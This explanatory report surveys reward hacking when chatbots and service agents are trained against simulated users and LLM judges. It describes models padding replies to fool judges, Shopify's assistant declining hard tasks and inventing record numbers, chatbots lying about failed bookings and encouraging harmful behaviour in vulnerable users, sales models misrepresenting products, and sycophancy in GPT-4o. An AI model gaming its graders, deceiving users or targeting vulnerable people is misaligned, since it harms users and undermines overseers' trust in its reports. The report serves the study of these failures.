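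The result affects how to read LOGIGEN's main score. Its best agent completed 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer in both training and testing. Several competing systems were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer, including Meituan's MUA-RL, whose largest agent scored 47.0%. Part of LOGIGEN's lead could come from its agent's familiarity with the simulated customer. This is unlikely to explain most of the lead, because imitating about 3,000 example conversations had already raised the agent's score from 40.7% to 62.7% before reinforcement learning began, and the main runs used the safer temperature of 1.0. Testing the agent with GPT-4.1 as the customer would have shown how much of the lead remained.

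### Padded replies that fooled a judge

In simulator hacking, an agent gains reward by influencing what the simulated customer says. Grader hacking exploits faults in the scoring and can happen without a customer. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, January 2026) provides a clear case of grader hacking.

Researchers at Stanford University trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to write the next line of everyday conversations between two people. The earlier lines were fixed and nobody replied to the model's line, so there was no simulated partner to exploit. An LLM judge compared each attempt with the line a person had written, awarding up to one point for similar meaning and up to one more for including the same information.

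The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Gandhi and colleagues then checked the models in two ways without the judge. They calculated the average log-probability each model gave to the real lines, where a number closer to zero means a better prediction, and had two people choose between the model's line and the real one in 100 conversations.

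| Training | Log-probability of real lines | Chosen over the real line |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of real lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of real lines, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The models trained on the judge's score wrote very long replies, confirmed details that nobody had questioned, asked needless questions and repeated recent lines word for word. Some put several alternative replies in brackets, which presumably improved the chance that one would match. The researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but other tricks replaced them. Such tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but it cost too much to use as the training judge.

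They had chosen their judge with some care. On 50 examples that people had rated, Claude Opus 4.5's scores for meaning and information correlated above 0.5 with the human ratings, and the cheaper judge agreed with Claude about as well. But those checks used ordinary replies, while training searched for replies that the judge overrated. Agreement on ordinary replies is weak evidence of how accurately the judge scores the replies that training finds.

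A developer can expose simulator hacking with a cross-simulator test, and grader hacking by having a new grader score the same conversations. The two kinds of hacking are harder to tell apart in Meituan's food-delivery system because the simulated customer also rates the agent.

### Shortcuts in Shopify's assistant

Grader hacking also appears in commercial training. Sidekick, an assistant from the e-commerce company Shopify, helps merchants run their online shops. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* (2025) describes the problems its engineers met, and is based on a talk that McNamara, Lafferty and Garner gave at a machine-learning conference on 14 July 2025.

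The engineers trained Sidekick with GRPO. A program first checked that the output had valid syntax and used existing fields, and then LLM judges scored its meaning. Sidekick learned to get past both checks. On difficult tasks, it explained why it could not help instead of trying. It also made up record numbers and used values that the system did not allow.

One shortcut involved customer tags, which are free-text labels that merchants attach to customers. When a merchant asked for all customers with enabled accounts, Sidekick searched for the tag "enabled" instead of checking the account status field. The query is valid and looks reasonable, but a merchant who used it to email customers could reach the wrong people or nobody.

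As at Stanford, carefully checking the judges had not prevented this. Shopify had at least three product experts label real conversations, then revised the judges' prompts to make the judges agree more closely with the experts. Agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the experts themselves was 0.69.

The engineers then updated the program and the judges to catch the shortcuts. The accuracy of the syntax checks rose from about 93% to 99%, and the judges' average correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.75. After these repairs, whole conversations were as good as those of a version trained by imitation. The account does not report that reinforcement learning did better than imitation, so on this measure the repairs restored lost quality.

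Shopify also has a simulated merchant, which replays the goals of real conversations to test new versions of Sidekick. Shopify was not using it in training at the time, so these shortcuts are not simulator hacking. It planned to do so later, which would expose Sidekick to both problems.

### More varied and less helpful customers

Zeng and colleagues conclude that more varied simulators reduce hacking, though the only variety they tested was raising the temperature. They also propose using several models as customers, adding personas and having customers interrupt. Suh and colleagues point to the related method of population-based training, in which an agent practises with many partners that change as it learns.

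Making a simulated customer more difficult is not enough to make it a better training partner. In their main study, Bao and colleagues made the customer less informative with a program that replaced each sentence of its replies with the word "inaudible", with a probability of 0, 0.2 or 0.4. The simulator still had its full reply in its record, like a caller who doesn't know that the line is bad. The replacements changed only what reached the agent, not the customer's goal or knowledge.

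The table gives the success of a Qwen agent with 4 billion parameters on τ²-bench retail tasks.

| Customer in training | Tested with full replies | Tested with 40% deletion |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| Full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| 20% deletion | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| 40% deletion | 47.1% | 39.2% |

The agents trained on incomplete replies handled them no better than the agent that had never seen any, and they did worse with full replies. Mixing the deletion rates or raising the rate gradually did not help. On a second set of booking tasks, a few of the agents trained on incomplete replies led by about 3 points, but three repeats of one training run differed by up to 6.1 points.

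Telling agents to ask more questions had little effect. On the booking tasks, a prompt made them ask five times as often after a deletion, but changed their success rate by less than 2 points in either direction. Bao and colleagues got better results by changing how training assigns credit. They had the agent write down what it knew and what was missing before each action, then compared turns from different rollouts that had reached the same situation. On booking tasks with 40% deletion, this raised a smaller agent's success rate from 72.0% to 76.8%.

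These results do not contradict LOGIGEN's, because deleting sentences removes information the agent needs, while a higher temperature varies how the customer gives it. Bao and colleagues also used one model to play the customer in both training and tests, so their study shows little about whether variety prevents an agent from adapting to one model's habits.

### Fitting the simulator to its users

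Another remedy is to make the simulator's replies more like those of the users it stands for. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derived a limit on the harm that unrealistic replies can do. Their measure of error, δᵢ, adds up the differences between the probabilities that the simulator and a real user give to each possible reply at turn i. If 5% of the probability is on the wrong replies, δᵢ is 0.1. For a conversation of H turns, counted from 0, with a reward of at most R_max at each turn, the limit in the earlier notation is

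|J(U,R̂) − J(Û,R̂)| ≤ R_max × Σᵢ (H − i) × δᵢ

An early error adds more to the limit than a later one of the same size because it can change every turn that follows. With seven turns and an error of 0.1 at each, the limit is 0.1 × (7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 2.8 times R_max. The limit grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length, which the researchers give as a main reason to improve simulators.

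That growth requires a reward at every turn. The paper's own experiments, like most training of service agents, give one reward at the end. The same derivation then yields R_max × Σᵢ δᵢ, or 0.7 times R_max in the example, which grows only in proportion to the conversation's length. Both figures are worst cases, and a simulator's odd replies do little harm if they leave the reward unchanged.

The experiments trained a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters to help users with mathematics and document editing. BLEU, the measure for editing, counts the words and phrases that the finished document shares with a target.

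| Training | Mathematics, % correct | Editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Fixed recorded conversations | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Role-playing simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

In mathematics, the difference between the two simulators is smaller than the variation between test runs. In editing, the difference is large, and training with the role-playing simulator left the assistant worse than no training. The researchers report that role-playing simulators accepted wrong answers and gave away parts of the correct one. Both simulators had access to the target document, so an assistant could have raised its training score by getting the simulator to reveal it, the same kind of exploit that Zeng and colleagues suspected.

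The study describes the fine-tuned simulator as aligned with human behaviour, but the simulator learned from conversations in which a larger chat model, Qwen3-235B, played the user instead of a person. The same model played the user in the tests. The editing result therefore shows that an assistant does better when the simulator it trains with resembles the users it later talks to, but not that fine-tuning made the simulator resemble people.

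In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used human data for a similar purpose at Meta. They trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on real conversations and on people's notes about why they had sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They then trained it further on 13 difficult behaviours found in those conversations, such as changing the requirements halfway through or not answering a clarifying question. An agent trained with this simulator averaged 29.54 across eight environments, compared with 26.10 for an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

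Phan and colleagues tested both agents with nine simulators that neither had trained with, and the first agent scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with every one. This is a much broader cross-simulator test than LOGIGEN's single change of customer. But the same two agents took every test, so a lucky training run would show up in all nine results, and they are not independent confirmations. Phan and colleagues did not test either agent with human users.

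### A detector that keeps learning

Developers can also reward a simulator directly for sounding human, but the simulator can then learn to hack its grader. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the development of UserLM-2.0, a successor to the fine-tuned UserLM-8B.

A small model, called a discriminator, was trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. The simulator earned a point for naturalness if the discriminator rated its messages as more likely real than not. It also earned reward for mentioning everything the user wanted and for ending the conversation at the right time. If it copied its instructions, repeated itself or began to answer as the assistant, its total reward fell to zero.

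A fixed discriminator stopped being useful within 75 training steps, because the simulator learned to get the maximum score from it by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of its new training data came from the latest steps, so that it would learn to detect the simulator's newest exploits, and half came from previous steps, so that it would still detect earlier ones.

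They compared this method with two LLM judges, one that rated naturalness from 1 to 5 and one that chose between a real and a simulated conversation. In the table, a conversation passes as human if at least one of three detectors classifies it as human. It is usable if it also covers at least 80% of what the user wanted, ends properly and avoids the basic faults.

| Reward for naturalness | Passes as human | Usable |
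|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Judge, rating | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Judge, choice | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Retrained discriminator | 71.8% | 46.2% |

Three of the four naturalness rewards produced a less natural simulator than using no such reward. A company that used an LLM judge to make its simulated customers more realistic could therefore make them less realistic, and then train a service agent on them.

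The simulator already passed as human 68.2% of the time before reinforcement learning, because it had learned from real users' messages, so the rise to 71.8% was small. On the strictest detector, trained separately for each simulator, its average score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 out of 100. The retrained discriminator therefore mostly limited the loss of naturalness while the simulator learned to stay on task. The share of the user's wishes that the simulator expressed rose from 76.0% to 88.0%, which accounts for much of the increase in usable conversations from 27.8% to 46.2%.

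That is useful progress on the main weakness of UserLM-8B, which often left out details of its goal. But when the user had seven separate wishes, only 12.6% of conversations were usable. A customer with two returns, an exchange and a fallback plan can easily have that many wishes. Gul and colleagues trained and tested the simulator on chatbot conversations with a single assistant model. They did not use it to train an agent, so nobody yet knows whether it would prevent simulator hacking.

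### Whether agents recognise simulated customers

No study published by early December 2026 appears to show service agents recognising simulated customers and treating them differently from real ones. Simulator hacking doesn't require recognition, since training reinforces whatever behaviour raises reward with the simulated customer.

Related research makes it plausible that an agent could do so. *User awareness in frontier models* reports that Claude behaved differently with a user identified as a prominent person in AI than with general users, even on tasks where identity should not have mattered. Simulated customers also leave clues. *TRACER* (2026) examined why customers played by language models seem artificial. For Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao models, a lack of typos, filler words and unfinished sentences was a reason in 94% to 99% of cases.

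## Chatbots that learned to manipulate vulnerable simulated users

Agents can also learn to treat one kind of simulated user differently from another. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration. Chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings learned to lie, to encourage drug use and theft, and to save the worst advice for the users who would reward it. The simulated users rated replies as their instructions described, so this was not simulator hacking. The harm came from the evaluation gap, since the replies that earned high ratings were bad for the user.

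### Four kinds of conversation

The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds, and each situation was one or two turns long.

| Conversation | The user's situation | What earns a high rating | Openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Has a problem such as gambling, drug use or violence | Approval of the harmful behaviour, from vulnerable users | 76,800 |
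| Booking | Wants a flight, room, table or event ticket, but the booking tool always fails | Not hearing about the error | 12,800 |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Having tried it, because the experience is always pleasant | 25,600 |
| Politics | Asks a politically charged question | Agreement | 12,800 |

The booking conversations are closest to customer service. The user cannot see the failed tool call, and the chatbot's instructions state that the user will not know about an error unless the chatbot mentions it. The instructions for rating its replies include the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." This setup made it easy for the chatbot to discover lying as a strategy, though customers of a real company often can't see its systems either.

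### From ratings to training

A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In the advice conversations, GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings instead, because Llama's were too unrealistic. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If the model put 60% on a rating of 8 and 40% on 9, the reward was 8.4.

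To imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the researchers kept only the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones. They then trained the chatbot with KTO, a method that makes replies like the positive examples more likely and replies like the negative ones less likely. Unlike GRPO, KTO does not need several attempts at the same conversation. The researchers repeated this cycle with new conversations from the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

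To measure harm, the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini grade conversations from 1 to 10 for faults such as lying, and they counted those that scored above the midpoint as problematic. For the advice conversations, they counted how often the simulated user went on to do the harmful thing.

When every user rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot began giving them within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist considers selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called this "more like a temporary loan" and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing. In the booking conversations, it claimed failed bookings had succeeded, ignored the error and asked for more details, or suggested the trip was a bad idea. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

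### Two vulnerable users in a hundred

Not everyone in therapy wants approval for drug use, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. The profiles of vulnerable users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rating instructions specified that they wanted approval for decisions such as overspending. The other users were independent and wanted the chatbot to talk them out of such decisions. The chatbot could read the profiles but not the rating instructions.

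Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour, and did so about as often as when the share was larger. Carroll says in a talk about the study, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, that the chatbot treated the other 98% appropriately or much as it had before training.

Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate encouragement 9 and caution 3, while everyone else does the reverse. A chatbot that cannot tell the two groups apart gets an average rating of 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 3 = 3.12 for encouragement and 8.88 for caution, so training favours caution. A chatbot that can tell them apart gets 9 from everyone by encouraging the vulnerable users and cautioning the rest.

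The way examples are selected gives vulnerable users extra weight. A chatbot that starts out cautious gets its lowest ratings from the vulnerable 2%. If the program ranks all users together, those conversations fall into the bottom sixteenth (6.25%) and supply about a third of the negative examples. In a post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of vulnerable users in the training data matters more than their share. If 2% of a service's million conversations were with vulnerable users, the chatbot would have 20,000 to learn from.

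The chatbot needs some sign of who is vulnerable, but the sign can be arbitrary. In one variant, half the users were vulnerable and differed from the rest only in liking red instead of blue. The chatbot learned to target them faster than it had learned to target gullible users. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to tell them apart during the conversation and often got it wrong, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

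The measurement could exaggerate the targeting because, for milder problems such as overspending, the judge counted encouragement as harmful only if it also saw that the user was gullible. But the chatbot's replies did change with the user's profile. In one comparison, a restaurant owner recovering from methamphetamine addiction asked whether to take a small dose to get through the week. The chatbot recommended it when the profile described dependence on its advice and argued against it when the profile described openness to alternatives.

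### How a good average hides the harm

Suppose the trained chatbot gives harmful replies in 90% of conversations with the vulnerable 2% of users and in no others. Harmful replies then occur in 1.8% of all conversations (0.02 × 0.90), so the chatbot gets 98.2% on a safety score that counts harmless conversations. In the rating example above, average satisfaction even rises, from 8.88 to 9.

If 1.8% of conversations contain a harmful reply, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 40% chance of seeing none (0.982⁵⁰). The reviewer would have to read 165 to have a 95% chance of finding one, and a single bad reply looks like an isolated mistake. Reading only conversations with vulnerable users would reveal the pattern quickly, but the reviewer would first have to know which cues the chatbot used to identify them.

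Standard tests are even worse at detecting the behaviour, because a test with no sign that the user is vulnerable never triggers it, however many questions are asked. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of flattery and one of toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on users who rewarded harm. For the therapy chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users, the scores were the same as before training.

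### Safety examples and filtering by a judge

The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they mixed examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. The therapy chatbot remained harmful even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. Its scores on the flattery and toxicity tests improved, however, so a company that relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy worked.

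In the other, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale. They also tried using the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently the best, and it failed in two ways.

In the therapy conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot learned from the ones that remained. For example, if "only you can decide" gets a higher rating than a clear warning and both replies pass the filter, training on the difference makes the chatbot more permissive. According to the researchers' post, the judge eventually removed almost 100% of the therapy conversations, so the chatbot had learned to produce replies it was never trained on.

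In the booking conversations, the judge failed to detect the harm, even though it had access to the tool errors and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking instead. When one user wanted tickets for an international film festival, the chatbot warned that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, since the ratings still reward hiding the error from the user and each new filter may only make the way the chatbot hides it subtler.

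The same judge would be more useful for checking replies before they reach users. It would have blocked most of the harmful replies in the therapy and politics conversations. It would not have solved the booking problem, but a direct record of failed tool calls could expose it.

### Whether real users reward such replies

The researchers created the vulnerable users and decided what they would reward. The study therefore shows what training does if such users exist and a chatbot can identify them, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail and for harmful actions to always turn out pleasantly. They argue that this matters little if even a small minority of real users give such feedback. That is a good answer for the therapy conversations, but the researchers chose the 2% share of vulnerable users rather than estimating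 it. The booking result doesn't depend on a vulnerable minority, because a false confirmation can please any customer who doesn't yet know it is false.

Some evidence suggests that real users reward replies that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations that a classifier had flagged as potentially disempowering, for example because the assistant might distort the user's beliefs. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Only some users leave ratings, and the result does not show that those who did were vulnerable or came to harm. GPT-4o also became too flattering after OpenAI's April 2025 update, which was trained partly on user feedback.

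*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested how much manipulative replies change what people do, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. How often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. The harm rates in the chatbot study describe replies, so they cannot be read as rates of injury to users.

### What the chatbot wrote about its motives

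Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering. It usually claimed to be acting for the user's good. With the restaurant owner, it wrote that it had to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". In rare cases, it wrote that it wanted control over the user.

This is weak evidence that the chatbot had aims beyond the conversation. In training, it was rewarded for one or two replies at a time, and never for whether a user came back. It was also instructed to keep asking itself why until it reached "the root" of its motivation, which encourages dramatic answers. The researchers point out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its reply. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot learned which replies earn high ratings from which users, and that its stated motives are text that fits those replies.

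The learned behaviour spread beyond the kind of conversations used in training. For instance, a chatbot trained on advice also lied about bookings. The behaviour does not require a long-term plan. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, where longer-term manipulation could be rewarded, but training became unstable and harm did not increase much.

### Newer models with a hidden sales goal

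Recent models can exploit a customer's vulnerability without any such training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) instructed 15 models to promote the option they would not normally recommend. In one case, an airline customer choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund mentioned that money was extremely tight. The model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts when it had no sales goal, but when given one, it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

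The researchers compared such messages with otherwise identical ones in which the customer had plenty of money. Across nine open-weight models, the sales goal raised the rate of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty. Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or money worries. Two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, did not, but the newest Google model showed one of the strongest effects. The problem has therefore not consistently grown or shrunk as models' general ability has improved.

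The study also helps explain why filtering with a judge is difficult. Jiang and colleagues asked LLM judges to separate sales replies that exploited a vulnerability from ordinary persuasion, using equal numbers of both. The best judges were correct about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small classifier trained on labelled examples reached 83%, but it did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from its training data.

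### Sales pitches trained on simulated buyers

A model can also learn to mislead from simulated buyers who only choose between two pitches. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches for a product, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different customers, chose between them. The models then learned to imitate the pitch most customers preferred. In a second version, they also learned to predict the customers' comments. The models were instructed to stay true to the product description.

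Afterwards, trained and untrained models wrote pitches for 1,024 new products. Simulated customers chose between the pitches, and GPT-4o checked them for misrepresentation.

| Training | Wins over the untrained model | Misrepresentation, untrained | Misrepresentation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
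| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one misleading pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description mentioned no material. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The Llama version with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, and the 14.0% rise came from the version that also learned from comments.

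The 14.0% increase is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and in two of the three gradings the untrained and trained models had the same rate, 2.54%. A repeat of the experiment with customers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city gave stronger evidence. The rate for the Llama version that learned from comments rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and all three gradings of the trained model gave higher rates than any grading of the untrained one.

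False claims can explain only a small part of the extra sales. Even if every misrepresented pitch in the last row of the table won all its comparisons instead of half of them, the win rate would rise by 1.3 points, but it actually rose by 5.9. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as style or exaggerations too vague for GPT-4o to flag. For Qwen, misrepresentation rose with almost no gain in sales. Misrepresentation therefore looks more like a side effect of training than a tradeoff between honesty and sales.

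El and Zou also trained models to write campaign statements and social media posts. Their most striking result is that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The check counted any number not in the original news article as disinformation. In the repeat experiment, the trained model again scored 4.79%, but the untrained one scored 2.70%, so the rise was 77.4%. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell with both audiences.

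The improvement in sales carried over to people. Thirty-eight participants compared pairs of descriptions for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This is very close to the simulated result. However, the statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, even though each person made about 24. Participants did not buy or receive anything, so a false claim could not disappoint them. El and Zou suggest that real customers might punish invented details.

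Simulated customers can also make sales pressure seem more effective than it is. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* compared them with real customers at the same points in sales conversations. After a pitch, 75.2% of simulated customers kept considering the offer, while 45.3% of real ones did. When the seller pressed for a decision, 10.7% of simulated customers resisted, compared with 18.9% of real ones. An agent trained on such simulated customers would learn to push harder than real customers tolerate.

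Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or rebuttal of *Moloch's Bargain* by early December 2026. The nearest results come from markets in which language models act as sellers without further training. In *Toolflation* (2026), models instructed only to compete rewrote descriptions of software tools, and all of them came to overstate what the tools could do. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that adding warranties to a reputation system nearly eliminated deception when sellers faced higher fees or debt, but made little difference during a price war. Unlike a buyer's choice between two pitches, a warranty makes a false claim costly to the seller after the sale.

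## Chatbots trained to win predicted likes and thumbs-up

Chatbots learned to manipulate vulnerable users whom researchers had simulated, but companies also train chatbots on the reactions of real users. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI each described the results of doing so. One of Meta's experimental chatbots began saying goodbye to people who had just said hello. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of release because it flattered users and endorsed their impulses.

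### Predicting a heart

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a reply and choose a heart emoji, which Meta calls a love reaction. They do this for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward.

Meta chose hearts partly because users who sent them tended to stay. Users who marked a 10 percentage point higher share of replies with a heart on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active 8 to 14 days later. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. This is weak evidence that more hearts mean lasting satisfaction. Contented people may send hearts and also come back, whatever the chatbot writes, and 10 points is a very large change for such a rare reaction. Meta's largest gain raised hearts from 0.1% of replies to 0.128%. At the rate found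 in the regression, that would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

The predictor is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, adapted to output a single probability. It reads up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's latest message and the chatbot's reply. If p is the predicted probability of a heart, the penalty in training is

−ln(p) if the reply received a heart, and −ln(1 − p) if it did not

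Hearts are so rare that a model could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one, so the researchers made hearts 10% of the million training examples. As a result, the model's scores are well above the real rate of hearts, but a developer can still use them to compare replies.

About 85% of the time, the predictor scored a reply with a heart higher than one without. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests, live experiments that randomly assign users to different versions. Meta had not trained any of these versions to raise the predictor's score, so the correlation does not show how well the predictor works on a chatbot trained to do so.

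A heart can also depend more on the user than on the reply. Someone who has just thanked the chatbot may send a heart regardless of what it says next. To test whether a model could learn to compare replies from single reactions, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired replies, one better and one worse, and randomly kept one reply from each pair. Accuracy fell by only 3% compared with training on the pairs. But the random choice made both labels equally likely for every prompt, whereas real hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, so Meta's own task was harder.

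### Three weights on love

The chatbot in the experiments was a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Its rewards came from the heart predictor and from two models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, trained on expert annotators' comparisons. Each of the three had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the heart predictor's weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

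Meta then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The table shows the heart results from this live test beside the scores from tests on fixed prompts. The safety column gives the share of replies that broke safety rules.

| Weight on love | Predicted hearts | Live hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
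| 0 | 0.0221 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 (+18%) | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 (+33%) | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, so the two trained versions received roughly 1,097 and 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 0.7% to 18.7% at the lower weight and 18.7% to 37.4% at the higher one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can send many hearts, so the true uncertainty is larger and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

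Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their average length changed by only 1% or 2%.

The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%, according to Han and colleagues. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. The model behind it learned from pairs of replies with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into the chance that an annotator prefers the first reply:

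P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If the published averages are on this scale, annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time at the higher weight, where the average dropped by 0.25, and about 52% of the time at the lower weight. According to the paper's introduction, the training produced up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". That is a fair description of the lower-weight version, but not of the higher-weight version that achieved the 28%.

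The predictor also gave low scores to justified refusals, since users seldom send a heart when the chatbot turns them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

### Goodbyes that nobody asked for

Both trained versions started ending some conversations for no reason. The lower-weight version answered one greeting with "It was nice chatting with you" and wished the user a wonderful day. Only the higher-weight version repeated its farewells. When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both versions also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question.

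Users often send a heart to close a pleasant chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The predictor learned to associate farewells with hearts, though a farewell in the middle of a conversation does not necessarily earn one. Meta's way of combining the rewards made this mistake easier to exploit, because each reward had its own prompts and the helpfulness model did not score replies to the prompts used for the love reward. Han and colleagues suggest giving credit for predicted hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness.

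The goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. At the higher weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2.1 percentage points. Even if each additional reply earned hearts at twice the usual rate, total hearts would rise by only about 2%, compared with the 28% Meta measured. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. Han and colleagues regard the predictor as useful only for tone and style, partly because it distinguished poorly between factual and false replies.

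### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released its update in full over 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is the usual term for such excessive agreement and flattery.

The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes involving ChatGPT's memory of users, and more recent training data. The model generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the new model in a small A/B test. Such tests measure ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use.

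Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update, which had good metrics, despite these impressions, and later called that decision "the wrong call". By Sunday it was clear the model was behaving badly. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on tests and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found it too sycophantic and advised against release. It also says the version won its A/B tests because people returned to it more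 often, and that managers prioritised engagement. The earlier version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so.

### How much OpenAI blamed the thumbs

OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account in May, it was more cautious, giving the thumbs signal as an example of a change that "may have played a part". It suggested that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

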